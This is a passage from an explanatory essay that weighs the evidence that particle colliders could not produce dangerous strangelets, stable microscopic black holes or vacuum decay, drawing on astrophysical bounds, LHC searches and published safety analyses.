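Dar and colleagues summed up their main result by saying that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, or 5 million in the slow case. Kent pointed out that this is a mistake. If p were as high as the bound allows, RHIC would make, on average, one dangerous strangelet in about 500 million years, so it would be more likely than not to destroy the Earth within that time.

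The bound is also much weaker for the LHC, whose lead beams were to have about 30 times the energy of RHIC's gold beams. If strangelets form only at that energy or above, far fewer natural collisions count as evidence of safety, and Dar and colleagues found that the safety margin shrinks by a factor of about 50,000. If the LHC had about as many collisions as RHIC, the bound on the risk would be about one in a thousand over ten years. They advised finding better limits for the LHC.

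### How both bounds can fail

The Moon bound fails if strangelets form only in the middle of the debris. Jaffe and colleagues called that assumption bizarre, because other particles do not come out of such collisions that way. Kent answered that the bound also fails if only collisions between two very heavy nuclei make strangelets in significant numbers, because collisions with lunar iron are then irrelevant, however fast the debris moves.

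The supernova bound holds in both of those cases but can fail if strangelets decay. A strangelet from RHIC would need only about a ten-millionth of a second to come to rest in nearby material and start absorbing nuclei. In space it would have to last for millions of years, until a star formed around it. Strangelets with any lifetime between the two would endanger the Earth without affecting stars. Jaffe and colleagues thought such a lifetime unlikely, because they expected strangelets that decay by shedding protons or neutrons to do so in less than a hundred-millionth of a second. The Moon bound does not have this weakness, because a strangelet that stopped in lunar soil would have as much time to react as one at RHIC.

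Each bound therefore covers only some of the cases that the other misses. Neither applies to a strangelet that forms only from very heavy nuclei and lives for, say, one second. Jaffe and colleagues conceded in their revised paper that under worst-case assumptions there is "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

Kent found other ways in which space differs from a laboratory. A strangelet in interstellar space meets almost nothing but hydrogen, and it might become harmless after absorbing hydrogen but keep growing by absorbing heavier nuclei. The recoil from each decay might also speed it up again until a later collision broke it apart.

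He also questioned whether positive strangelets are always harmless. Inside the Sun, pressure would overcome the repulsion between them and other nuclei, and a runaway reaction could start. A strangelet from RHIC could hardly reach the Sun by itself, but people send spacecraft towards the Sun and sometimes reuse detector parts, so a spacecraft could carry one there. The supernova argument covers this danger, but the argument from the Moon's survival does not, because a positive strangelet would do no harm on the Moon.

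Jaffe and colleagues replied that the assumptions needed to escape the bounds do not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. This is true, and it is a good reason not to read the weaker bounds as estimates of the risk. But Kent is right to doubt the stronger bounds. Physicists normally, and rightly, drop an idea that has a 1% chance of being correct, but a bound of 2 in 100 billion requires them to be almost perfectly sure that iron is a fair substitute for gold, which nobody had shown in 1999.

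### What RHIC and later searches added

By 2008 Ellis and colleagues could use several years of data from RHIC itself. The proportions of the different particles in its debris matched a simple model in which they all come from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. In this model each extra proton or neutron makes a nucleus rarer by the factor

penalty = e^(−(m − μ)/T)

Here m is the mass of a proton or neutron, about 939 MeV, and T is the temperature in energy units, about 165 MeV. μ measures how far matter outnumbers antimatter in the hot matter made in the collision. At the LHC μ is close to zero, so each added proton or neutron makes a nucleus about 300 times rarer. Ellis and colleagues calculated that an ordinary nucleus of 10 protons and neutrons is suppressed by a factor of 3 × 10⁻²⁵ relative to a single proton or neutron. They put the chance of making one such nucleus this way at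 about 10⁻¹³ over the LHC's whole heavy-ion programme. A strangelet of the same size should be rarer still.

The formula also shows why more energy makes strangelets less likely. As the collision energy rises, the temperature levels off, but the protons and neutrons of the original nuclei spread out over a wider range of speeds. This leaves fewer of them in any one place, so μ falls and the penalty grows. Experiments confirm the trend. Each added proton or neutron made a nucleus about 50 times rarer at the AGS and about 300 times rarer at CERN's more energetic Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS).

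The data were evidence against the one proposed mechanism that might have favoured strangelet production at RHIC. Some theorists had suggested that a drop of quark matter could cool slowly by shedding strange antiquarks, and so end up rich in strange quarks. The matter at RHIC flew apart within about 10⁻²³ seconds, too fast for that kind of cooling.

These results also make the Moon bound more credible. If strangelets form more easily at low energies, the bound need not count only collisions at RHIC's energy. RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the furnace model worked for them as it had for gold. The particles' speeds were spread about as widely as Jaffe and colleagues had assumed, or more widely. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee accepted in its *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* that this evidence reinforced the earlier case. It is still evidence by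 analogy, because the measured particles had at most three strange quarks each, and a dangerous strangelet might need more than twenty.

Physicists have also looked for strangelets directly. At the AGS they found none, which put the rate below about one in a billion collisions for strangelets that live longer than 50 billionths of a second. Searches at the SPS set limits between one in 10 million and one in a billion. *Search for Exotic Strange Quark Matter in High Energy Nuclear Reactions* reports one of the AGS searches and notes that no earlier experiment of this kind had found clear evidence of strangelets either.

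The STAR experiment at RHIC looked for strangelets with detectors close to the beam line, behind magnets that sweep away ordinary charged particles. Tang's *Strangelet search at RHIC* describes a first search that sampled 100 million gold collisions. Ellis and colleagues give STAR's limit as less than one strangelet per million central collisions, in which the nuclei meet nearly head-on. They also report that searches among cosmic rays and in ordinary matter on Earth found none. A strangelet of 100 baryons in ordinary matter might have a charge of 7, which would make it look like nitrogen with about seven times the normal mass.

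None of these searches could have shown beforehand that RHIC was safe. A limit of one strangelet in a billion collisions still allows about 200 in 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, and one could be enough to cause a disaster. The searches are useful mainly for testing models of how strangelets might form.

### Whether strange matter exists

Witten's suggestion has been neither confirmed nor ruled out. Strange matter is stable if its energy per baryon is below about 930 MeV, the value for iron, and would be metastable between 930 and 939 MeV. As *The properties of strange quark matter and evolution of strange quark stars* (2026) explains, matter made only of up and down quarks must have an energy per baryon above 930 MeV to be consistent with ordinary nuclear physics.

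Physicists cannot yet calculate this energy from first principles, so they use models with adjustable parameters. *Scaling and universality in strange quark stars* (2025) finds that two common models each allow stable strange matter only for some parameter values. Very dense stars should be quark matter throughout if strange matter is stable, but otherwise may have a quark core under layers of ordinary nuclear matter.

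Researchers currently study models in which strange matter is stable and models in which it is unstable. *Stability and Structural Properties of Hot Quark Stars within Perturbative QCD* (2026) explores stars made of stable strange matter. *Bayesian approach study of hybrid neutron stars* (2025) uses parameters that make strange matter unstable, because the hybrid stars it studies could not exist otherwise. *Constraints on QCD-based equation of state of quark stars* (2025) compares both kinds of star with the measured masses and sizes of neutron stars.

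Physicists haven't settled in four decades whether strange matter is unstable, so the case for a collider's safety shouldn't depend on it. The stronger reasons for confidence are that a strangelet would probably be positively charged and that a hot collision is a very poor way to make one.

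## Independent arguments about microscopic black holes

The Moon and supernova bounds on strangelets leave some cases uncovered. For black holes at the LHC, two physicists tried to avoid such gaps with a series of arguments, each meant to hold even if the earlier ones failed.

### Why extra dimensions matter

A black hole forms when matter or energy is packed into a space so small that nothing can escape its gravity. With ordinary gravity, two particles would have to collide at about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ TeV to make one, roughly 170 trillion times the LHC's 14 TeV. Physicists call this energy the Planck mass because they express masses in units of energy. In 1999, Jaffe and colleagues therefore concluded that established physics "firmly excluded" a black-hole disaster at RHIC.

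That conclusion assumes that gravity follows the same law at every distance. In 1998 the physicists Arkani-Hamed, Dimopoulos and Dvali suggested that space might have extra dimensions that only gravity can enter, curled up too small for anyone to have noticed. Normally, halving the distance between two masses makes their attraction 4 times stronger. With two extra dimensions, it would become 16 times stronger once the masses were closer together than the size of those dimensions. Gravity could then match the other forces at a few TeV, and the true Planck mass would be that low. The extra dimensions would need a size of about

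R ≈ (ħc/M) × (M₄/M)^(2/n)

n is the number of extra dimensions, M is the true Planck mass and M₄ is the ordinary one. The term ħc/M is a length, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres if M is 1 TeV. With that value of M, two extra dimensions would each be about half a millimetre across, three would be 3.6 nanometres (nm) and four would be 0.01 nm, a tenth of the size of an atom. A single extra dimension would be so large that we would already have noticed it, unless it was strongly curved, which physicists call "warped".

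In 2001 Dimopoulos and Landsberg, and separately Giddings and Thomas, worked out what this would mean for colliders. Dimopoulos and Landsberg predicted that the LHC might make up to about one black hole per second (cited in Plaga 2008, *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*). The 1999 calculation relied on a law of gravity that nobody had tested at such short distances, and there was now a respectable theory in which that law was wrong, though nobody had found an error in the calculation itself.

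### Evaporation

The main safety study is Giddings and Mangano's *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). Giddings had co-written one of the 2001 papers, and Mangano also worked on CERN's safety report. Ord and colleagues cite the study as a good example of limiting a risk with several separate arguments, although it never gives a probability.

The first argument was that a microscopic black hole would evaporate before it could swallow anything. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes give off radiation, and that smaller ones are hotter. A hole light enough for the LHC to make should vanish in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, and light would travel only about the width of the hole in that time.

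Nobody has observed this radiation, and Giddings and Mangano concede that Hawking's original derivation applies physics at energies where it probably does not hold. Other physicists have since derived the same result in ways that avoid this problem. Some have also studied fluids containing a region that sound cannot escape, just as light cannot escape a black hole, and the equations for these fluids predict the same kind of radiation.

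A more general argument doesn't depend on Hawking's calculation. In quantum mechanics, a heavy particle decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law forbids it. Ordinary particles could carry away every conserved quantity in a black hole made from quarks and gluons, so the black hole should be able to decay back into them. Ellis and colleagues add that the decay rate is tied to the production rate, so a black hole that a collider makes easily should also decay quickly.

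### Electric charge

Even if all this is wrong and the holes are stable, most of them would have an electric charge, because they come from colliding quarks, which are charged. Physicists have thoroughly measured how charged particles lose energy in matter, and the loss doesn't depend on what is inside the particle. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop a hole with one unit of charge if its mass was below about 7 TeV, even at the high speed a cosmic ray would give it. The Sun would stop charged holes of well over 100 TeV. Cosmic rays would therefore have left billions of these holes inside the Earth and the Sun, and neither has been destroyed.

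This argument fails for a stable hole only if the hole quickly becomes neutral. The known way for that to happen is the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of charged particles and the hole absorbs the ones that cancel its charge. This mechanism depends on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. If those principles are wrong, the hole should keep its charge and the Earth or the Sun should stop it. An error in them would therefore undermine the first argument but support the second. This is unusual, because arguments that rely on the same theory normally fail together.

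The protection is incomplete because the Schwinger mechanism works outside the hole's edge, while Hawking radiation involves the edge itself. Some unknown property of the edge might therefore prevent Hawking radiation but allow the Schwinger mechanism. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but they assumed it anyway.

Neutral holes are much harder to rule out. One made by a cosmic ray would pass through the Earth and collide with only about one particle on the way. The supernova argument for strangelets does not rule them out either, because neutral holes made in space would leave the galaxy without stopping in a star. Most neutral holes from the LHC would also move too fast for the Earth's gravity to hold them, but a few might be slow enough to stay.

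### How fast a trapped hole would grow

Giddings and Mangano next calculated how long a trapped hole would take to consume the Earth. Its mass grows at the rate

growth = π × r² × ρ × v

where r is the distance within which it pulls matter in, ρ is the density of that matter and v is the speed at which the two meet. They divided the growth into three stages.

1. At first the hole is far smaller than a nucleus. It drifts through rock at no more than 11 kilometres per second, the Earth's escape velocity, and swallows a nucleus whenever its gravity exceeds the electrical forces that hold the nucleus in place.
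2. Once r is larger than an atom, about 0.1 nm, many atoms fall in together like a fluid. The speed of sound in the material now limits the flow.
3. When r exceeds the size of the extra dimensions by a factor of about five, gravity returns to its ordinary strength and growth slows drastically.

How long a microscopic black hole would take to consume the Earth depends largely on the crossover distance, beyond which gravity behaves normally. If that distance is the size of an atom, the hole weighs about 100,000 tonnes by the time it reaches the crossover but gains only about a tenth of a gram a year, so consuming the Earth would take hundreds of billions of years. The length of this last stage is inversely proportional to the crossover distance. At 20 nm it takes about 3 billion years, and the stage before it may take about as long. If the crossover distance is below 20 nm, the Sun would therefore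 die before the hole did any harm, but if it is larger, the hole could destroy the Earth first.

| Extra dimensions | Size if the Planck mass is 1 TeV | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly curved | depends on the curvature | about 300,000 years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 2 | 0.5 mm | tens of thousands of years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
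| 3 | 3.6 nm | about 6 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 4 or more | 0.01 nm or less | over 100 billion years | about 10 million years (neutron star) |

Giddings and Mangano made these times deliberately pessimistic. For the Earth, they chose the fastest growth they could justify, for example by treating solid rock as a liquid and ignoring any slowing from the radiation that infalling matter gives off. For stars, they chose the slowest growth.

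### Evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars

Giddings and Mangano used white dwarfs to assess the dangerous cases, which are those with one or two extra dimensions. A white dwarf is the remains of a burnt-out star, with about the mass of the Sun and the size of the Earth. A black hole would grow about 19,000 times faster in a white dwarf than in the Earth. If the Earth were at risk within the Sun's lifetime, old white dwarfs should already have disappeared.

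For this to count as evidence, cosmic rays have to make black holes on the star, and the star has to stop those black holes. A strong magnetic field would reduce the cosmic rays' energy before they arrived, so Giddings and Mangano used only stars with fields below a few hundred thousand gauss. They estimated that even if every cosmic ray was an iron nucleus, the least favourable composition, such a star would trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. With harsher assumptions about how much of the collision's energy goes into the black hole, they estimated that it would still trap over 100 in 50 million years.

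To judge whether a white dwarf can stop a black hole, they calculated how much matter the hole must cross before it stops. With two extra dimensions, a 14 TeV hole must cross up to 6.5 × 10¹⁵ grams per square centimetre. A path through the centre of a white dwarf of one solar mass contains about twice as much, 13 × 10¹⁵ grams per square centimetre.

They listed eight suitable stars, with masses from 0.97 to 1.25 times the Sun's. Astronomers estimate the stars' ages from how far they have cooled. Four are about 100 to 150 million years old, and the other four are at least about a billion. WD2159-754 is the oldest, at about 2.5 billion years, though another measurement suggests that it is less massive than they assumed. Losing one star would hardly matter, since black holes should destroy a white dwarf within a few thousand years in the cases that most threaten the Earth.

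The two parts of the argument cover overlapping ranges of the crossover distance. If it is below 20 nm, black holes would grow too slowly in the Earth to matter, and if it is above 1.5 nm, white dwarfs would have been destroyed within about 5 million years. Either calculation could therefore be wrong by a fair amount, and the two would still cover every possible distance.

Neutron stars are even denser than white dwarfs and would stop a neutral hole within a fraction of a millimetre. However, most cosmic rays energetic enough to make such a hole would lose that energy in the star's magnetic field before reaching the surface. Even the weakest known fields, about 100 million gauss, would leave a typical proton with at most around 2 × 10¹⁷ eV, barely enough to match the LHC. Giddings and Mangano avoided this problem by considering neutron stars that orbit with a companion star. Cosmic rays would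 make holes on the companion, and some of the neutral ones would fly into the neutron star unaffected by its field. If 10% of cosmic rays are protons, a typical pair would have sent about ten of the heaviest holes into the neutron star during its life. This check fails if nearly all cosmic rays at those energies are heavy nuclei, so white dwarfs remain the better evidence.

### Plaga's objections

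Rainer Plaga, a physicist in Bonn, published two objections in August 2008. He accepted Giddings and Mangano's calculations but argued that they had left out some kinds of black hole.

Plaga's first objection concerns holes that evaporate slowly. It uses a model that Casadio and Harms published in 2002, in which a small hole radiates very weakly and its power rises as it gains mass. In Plaga's example, a trapped hole reaches about a kilogram in less than three milliseconds. By then it radiates about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, enough to push away further matter, so it stops growing. That power is equivalent to a 12-megaton bomb exploding every second, or about 1,300 times the heat that flows out of the Earth. In a white dwarf, the hole would add only about a ten-thousandth to what the star already gives off, so the star's survival would be no evidence that the Earth is safe.

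Giddings and Mangano replied the same month in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008). They pointed out that the power of Hawking radiation depends on a hole's radius. The hole in Plaga's example has a radius of about 100 nm, so it would emit 10⁻⁷ watts, 10²³ times less than he claimed. They said he had used a formula for ordinary gravity, in which a hole of that mass would be far smaller and hotter. At the power he claimed, his hole would radiate much more than Hawking predicted, although he had assumed it would radiate less. Without that radiation to limit its growth, the hole would also consume white dwarfs, and the original argument would apply.

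In a 2009 revision, Plaga replied that he had used Casadio and Harms's formula, not Hawking's. This doesn't seem to remove the problem, because he set the overall strength of that formula by matching it to the ordinary-gravity result at a mass of 190 tonnes. At that mass, an ordinary black hole would be hundreds of trillions of times smaller than his.

Casadio, Fabi and Harms, who invented the model, also disagreed with Plaga, and argued against catastrophic growth in *Possibility of Catastrophic Black Hole Growth in the Warped Brane-World Scenario* (2009). According to Plaga, they reached this conclusion because they considered only cases in which the hole evaporates before it can grow quickly. He calculated that it could survive long enough if the extra dimension was curved on a scale above about 15 micrometres, and experiments at the time allowed scales up to 44 micrometres. He was right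 that they had not excluded those values. But a hole that survives and grows would still have to leave white dwarfs intact, and whether it would depends on the disputed radiation.

Plaga's second objection is simpler and, I think, better. Giddings and Mangano considered only holes with at least three times the Planck mass, because the usual theory of black holes becomes unreliable below that. Lighter holes might still form, and they might interact more weakly than the theory predicts and pass straight through a white dwarf. Plaga estimated that, with two extra dimensions, an interaction about ten times weaker than expected would let them do so. He argued that such a cutoff may suit pure research but not an analysis of disaster risk, as Johnson reports in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Giddings and Mangano did not address this objection in their reply.

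This is a gap in the white-dwarf argument, because a hole's growth depends mostly on its long-range gravity, which physicists understand well, while whether a white dwarf would stop it depends on what happens at very short range. The gap doesn't make a disaster likely, since the light holes would still have to be both stable and neutral, contrary to everything physicists expect. But it is a reason to prefer the study's conclusion of "no risk of any significance" to the phrase "no conceivable danger" in CERN's safety report, which relied on the study.

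Plaga also suggested raising the LHC's energy in small steps and checking for signs of danger before each one. The energy did rise in steps, from 7 to 8 to 13 TeV, but it started low because of technical problems.

### What the LHC has found

Experimenters have searched for black holes at each of those energies. They look for the many energetic particles that an evaporating black hole would send out in all directions. Collisions that involve only known physics more often produce a few narrow sprays of particles, called jets.

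The first search for microscopic black holes with CMS, one of the LHC's two large general-purpose detectors, found none (*Search for Microscopic Black Hole Signatures at the Large Hadron Collider*, 2010). A later search also found none (*Search for microscopic black holes in pp collisions*, 2013). The latest, *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons* (2026), covers data from 2016 to 2018.

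| CMS result | Collision energy | Amount of data, compared with 2010 | Black-hole masses excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7 TeV | 1 | below 3.5–4.5 TeV |
| 2013 | 8 TeV | about 340 times | below 4.3–6.2 TeV |
| 2026 | 13 TeV | about 3,900 times | below 8.4–11.4 TeV |

Each range covers different assumptions about the number of extra dimensions, the Planck mass and how the holes spin and decay. The latest limits hold at 95% confidence. *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons* also cites two searches by ATLAS, the other general-purpose detector. In one, ATLAS looked for very light "quantum" black holes, which would decay into only a few particles, using about as much data as the latest CMS search.

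These limits apply mainly to holes that evaporate, which are the harmless kind. CMS selected collisions with at least about 0.9 to 1.05 TeV of energy in jets, so it would usually miss a stable, neutral hole that escaped the detector and left little trace. CMS did simulate holes that evaporate only partly and leave a stable remnant, but those still produce many visible particles.

Evidence about the Planck mass is more useful because it does not depend on whether the holes evaporate. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) cites LHC searches for gravity escaping into extra dimensions, which put the Planck mass above 3.5 TeV. Laboratory measurements of gravity also limit the size of extra dimensions to 37 micrometres. If there are two extra dimensions, the formula above gives a Planck mass of at least about 3.6 TeV. If a hole must have at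 least three times the Planck mass, the lightest would be nearly 11 TeV, so the LHC, at 14 TeV, could produce holes only in a narrow range of masses.

### Whether the bounds hold at 100 TeV

Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated the safety calculation for the proposed 100 TeV collider, assuming that black holes never evaporate. With three or more extra dimensions, a hole would take longer than the solar system's lifetime to consume the Earth. They set aside the case of one extra dimension because it needs very finely tuned curvature, and concentrated on the case of two.

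Charged holes are still excluded, because a white dwarf would stop them at any speed and cosmic rays with enough energy are common enough to have made them. Even with a Planck mass of 14 TeV, at which the collider would make no holes, a white dwarf would have stopped one during its lifetime if as few as about 1 in 70,000 of the relevant cosmic rays were protons. Observations show a much larger share.

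For neutral holes, the white-dwarf argument holds only up to a Planck mass of 7.3 TeV. Heavier holes arrive faster, because more energetic cosmic rays are needed to make them, and their gravity interacts more weakly with matter. Above 7.3 TeV, they would pass through even a white dwarf of 1.2 solar masses. Better knowledge of cosmic rays would barely raise this limit, which is only 7.4 TeV if all cosmic rays are protons. Neutron stars could stop the holes, but too few of the right cosmic rays reach these stars, so they give a weaker limit of 4.1 to 5.4 TeV, depending on the share of protons among cosmic rays.

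This leaves a gap for Planck masses between about 7.3 and 14 TeV, where the collider could make neutral holes that astronomical observations do not exclude. According to Sokolov and Pshirkov's formulas, such a hole would take more than two million years to consume the Earth. They also counted only holes of at least five times the Planck mass, a stricter cutoff than Giddings and Mangano's three, so Plaga's second objection applies more strongly. Their calculation doesn't cover lighter holes, which the collider could make at higher Planck masses too.

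The case for safety at 100 TeV therefore relies more on evaporation than it did for the LHC, at least if there are two extra dimensions. Evaporation is still a strong argument, but a theoretical one, and the white dwarfs provided evidence of safety in case the theory was wrong. Sokolov and Pshirkov suggested two ways to strengthen the observational evidence before anyone builds the machine. Astronomers could look for old neutron stars in the dense gas clouds near the centre of the galaxy, where cosmic rays would make more black holes. They could also measure the flow of neutrinos with energies above about 100,000 TeV. Neutrinos have no charge, so a neutron star's magnetic field would not keep them out.

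## Vacuum decay, and why our own survival is weak evidence

The Moon and old white dwarfs are useful evidence about strangelets and black holes because astronomers can see that they have survived. The same check doesn't work for vacuum decay, which would spread at almost the speed of light. A star it had destroyed would keep shining in our sky until the decay reached us too.

### A vacuum that may not be the lowest

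In physics, a vacuum is a state of space with no particles, though fields still fill it. One of them is the Higgs field, which gives electrons, quarks and other particles their masses. Its strength today is about 246 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) everywhere.

On a graph of the energy of empty space against the strength of the Higgs field, our universe sits in a valley at 246 GeV. If the curve keeps rising beyond the valley, our vacuum is stable. If it rises to a hilltop and then drops below the level of our valley, our vacuum is metastable, which means it lasts until something pushes the field over the hill or the field gets through by quantum tunnelling, which occasionally takes a system past a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb.

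The change would begin in a small bubble. A forum essay, *Destroying the universe*, compares this to opening a fizzy drink. The gas has less energy outside the liquid, but a bubble needs energy to make its surface, so very small bubbles dissolve again. For a vacuum bubble of radius R with a thin wall, the balance is

energy = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ε

where σ is the energy needed for each unit of wall area and ε is the energy released by each unit of volume. A bubble at rest shrinks if its radius is below 2σ/ε and grows if it is above. Once it grows, the released energy drives the wall outwards at close to the speed of light. Particles inside would have different properties, and chemistry as we know it would be impossible.

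### What the measured masses imply

Physicists can work out the shape of the valley floor from the mass of the Higgs particle, about 125 GeV. For much stronger fields they have to extrapolate with the Standard Model, the established theory of particles. In that theory the energy at high field strength is approximately

energy = λ × h⁴ / 4

where h is the strength of the field and λ measures how strongly the field acts on itself. λ is about 0.13 at low energies, but it changes as h rises. The top quark, the heaviest known particle, pushes it down. If λ becomes negative, so does the energy, and our valley is not the lowest place.

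Whether the vacuum is stable depends on a very small difference in the top quark's mass. In an illustration from *The cosmological constant and scale hierarchies with emergent gauge symmetries* (2024), λ reaches zero at around 10¹⁰ GeV if the mass is 173 GeV, but stays positive up to the Planck mass if it is 171 GeV. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (Baer and Barger, 2026) puts the highest mass that allows a completely stable vacuum at 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV and compares this limit with several measurements.

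| How physicists obtained the mass | Top-quark mass (GeV) | Compared with the limit for stability |
|---|---|---|
| CMS, from rates of top-quark production | 170.5 ± 0.8 | about one standard deviation below |
| Average of results from production rates | 172.1 ± 0.6 | within one standard deviation above |
| Global fit that includes briefly bound top-quark pairs | 172.81 ± 0.26 | about 2.6 standard deviations above |
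| CMS, from the particles that top quarks decay into | 171.77 ± 0.37 | not directly comparable |

The CMS figure in the first row would rise by about 1 GeV, to almost exactly the limit, if the analysis included some effects it left out. The last measurement is the most precise single one of its kind, but it determines a setting in simulation software. According to Baer and Barger, this setting differs from the mass the theory uses by 0.6 to 0.9 GeV, which is more than the measurement's stated error.

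The vacuum is therefore probably metastable, but this isn't settled. *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond* (2024) finds that a shift of less than two standard deviations in the top quark's mass and the strength of the strong nuclear force would make the vacuum stable. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) also finds that current measurements don't rule out stability. *Destroying the universe* puts the chance of a metastable Higgs field at about 70%, allowing for the possibility that unknown particles change the extrapolation. That is one writer's judgement, but it seems reasonable.

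A metastable vacuum is not an urgent danger by itself, because its expected lifetime, according to Baer and Barger, is much longer than the age of the universe. The worry is that a violent enough collision in a collider might start a bubble far sooner.

### The comparison with cosmic rays

In 1983 nobody knew the mass of the Higgs particle or the top quark. In *How stable is our vacuum?*, Hut and Rees (1983) used an argument that didn't require either mass, based on cosmic rays that collide with each other in space.

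These collisions could have happened anywhere in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. A bubble that began almost anywhere in that region would have reached us too. Hut and Rees calculated that the region has survived about 100,000 collisions with energies of 10¹¹ GeV or more, at least 7 million times the energy of the LHC's collisions. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was "completely negligible".

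For collisions at the LHC's energy, the natural record is far longer. Cosmic rays have produced about 100,000 LHC programmes' worth on the Earth, which is only a tiny part of the total. The Sun has about 12,000 times the Earth's surface area, a typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars, and the observable universe has roughly a trillion galaxies. If cosmic rays are about as common elsewhere, they have produced the equivalent of very roughly 10³¹ LHC programmes. The speed of the debris weakened the argument for strangelets, but it doesn't matter here, because a growing bubble would expand at nearly the speed of light wherever it started.

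The 1983 argument did not directly cover collisions between heavy nuclei, which bring many particles together at once. In *Vacuum Stability*, Hut recalls extending the argument to these collisions in a talk at Brookhaven that September. He again found no reason to worry, but thought that better knowledge of which nuclei make up the most energetic cosmic rays would sharpen the limits.

### Why a collision is unlikely to start a bubble

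Now that physicists have measured the relevant masses, they can calculate what it would take to push the Higgs field over the hill. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) does this for a hilltop at about 10¹⁰ GeV, the position the best current measurements suggest. A bubble grows only if the field inside it is beyond the hilltop and the bubble is wide enough for the energy it releases to exceed the energy its edge requires. Strumia simulated bubbles of many strengths and widths, and these two conditions predicted well which would grow.

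The least energy that such a bubble needs is about 500 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram person by one metre. An LHC collision has about 200 million times less. Even with enough energy, the field would have to be strong and smooth over the whole bubble. That takes many overlapping Higgs quanta, the particles of the field, acting together as the photons in a laser beam do. The number needed is about

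N ≈ 4π / |λ| ≈ 1,000

and giving each quantum more energy does not reduce it.

Two colliding particles almost never produce a thousand Higgs quanta in this arrangement. Strumia estimates that the chance falls exponentially with the number of quanta, to roughly e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁴³⁴. This is about as small as the factor that suppresses spontaneous decay, so a collision makes decay hardly any more likely.

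He considered two ways this could be wrong. Some earlier calculations suggested that the rate of producing many Higgs particles might grow enormously with their number, an idea called "Higgsplosion". But those calculations become unreliable at the particle numbers where the rate would become large. The first calculation to cover that range used a different method and found that the rate stays exponentially small.

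The other possibility is that a collision helps the field to tunnel. If the two vacua have nearly equal energies, so that a bubble has a thin wall, a collision at the best energy can shrink the exponent to about 16% of its usual value. For the Higgs field, that would turn e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ into about e⁻¹⁶⁰. But the thin-wall approximation does not suit the Higgs field, because its other vacuum could be far lower in energy than ours. Strumia's approximation for thick walls gives no reduction, and an earlier numerical study of a similar field found hardly any. He acknowledges that his approximation cannot capture the full problem, so this step deserves less confidence than the count of quanta.

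He then estimated how many cosmic-ray collisions could have reached the energy of the hilltop. Hut and Rees had in effect assumed that cosmic rays are spread evenly through space. If small objects such as highly magnetised neutron stars produce them, the rays are much denser near their sources and collide more often. This could raise the number of collisions by a factor of between a million and 10⁵⁹. Even on the assumptions that give the most collisions, the total is below e¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁶⁹. The expected number of decays from all these collisions is then at most e¹⁶⁰ × e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁶⁵.

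If this is right, cosmic rays would not have triggered vacuum decay even in a metastable universe, so the absence of decay hardly tests the theory. A cautious bound on the probability of decay requires a low estimate of the number of collisions, whereas Strumia used a high one to show that cosmic rays are harmless. With Hut and Rees's 100,000 collisions, the absence of decay limits the probability per collision at 10¹¹ GeV to a few in 100,000. The theoretical probability is hundreds of powers of ten lower. Cosmic rays also don't test what would happen if a thousand particles with such energies met at one point, because that has never happened in nature.

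However, the theoretical argument applies only to the Standard Model's Higgs field. Our vacuum might be metastable in some other way, and nobody has a comparable calculation for an instability that no established theory describes. Cosmic rays still provide most of the evidence about such cases.

### Whether small black holes could seed decay

Some physicists have argued that a very small, hot black hole could help a vacuum bubble form, much as a rough spot in a glass helps bubbles form in a drink by supplying part of their surface. *Destroying the universe* lists Burda and colleagues (2015) and Gregory (2024) as supporting this claim, and Shkerin and Sibiryakov (2021) and Geller and Telem (2026) among those who argue that decay would remain exponentially slow. Strumia also thinks decay would remain slow, arguing that the heat around the black hole would also raise the barrier to decay.

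Astronomers could help settle this by finding a black hole in the last stages of evaporation. It would have shrunk through the sizes at which the effect should be strongest, so our survival would show that the effect is weak or absent. Astronomers have not confirmed any such black hole, possibly because none ever formed. In that case, the universe's survival is no evidence either way.

### What a survivor can learn

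*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argues against treating our survival as straightforward evidence of safety, as the argument from cosmic rays has done so far. It also argues that many earlier bounds gave a false sense of security. However dangerous the universe is, every observer lives on a planet that has survived so far. The paper suggests that our survival does not even seem to rule out a universe in which vacuum decay typically sterilises a neighbourhood like ours every 10,000 years and the Earth has been extremely lucky.

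Suppose two universes each have a million stars like the Sun, and each star has a planet where observers will evolve unless something destroys it. In the safe universe, nothing does. In the dangerous one, some process destroys 999 of every 1,000 stars at random, along with their planets, before observers evolve, leaving a thousand inhabited planets. Observers in both universes then look at their own planet and at 100 other stars of the same age.

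| What observers find | Safe universe | Dangerous universe |
|---|---|---|
| Their own planet has survived | all of them | all of them |
| All 100 other stars have survived | all of them | about one in 10³⁰⁰ |
| All 100 other stars have survived, if destruction spreads at the speed of light | all of them | all of them |

Our own survival is biased evidence of safety, because observers on destroyed planets cannot report what happened. The survival of other stars does not have this bias, since we could have lived to see them missing. This is why white dwarfs are good evidence about black holes. Vacuum decay would destroy observers at the moment they would have seen the damage, so for that risk the survival of other stars is biased evidence too.

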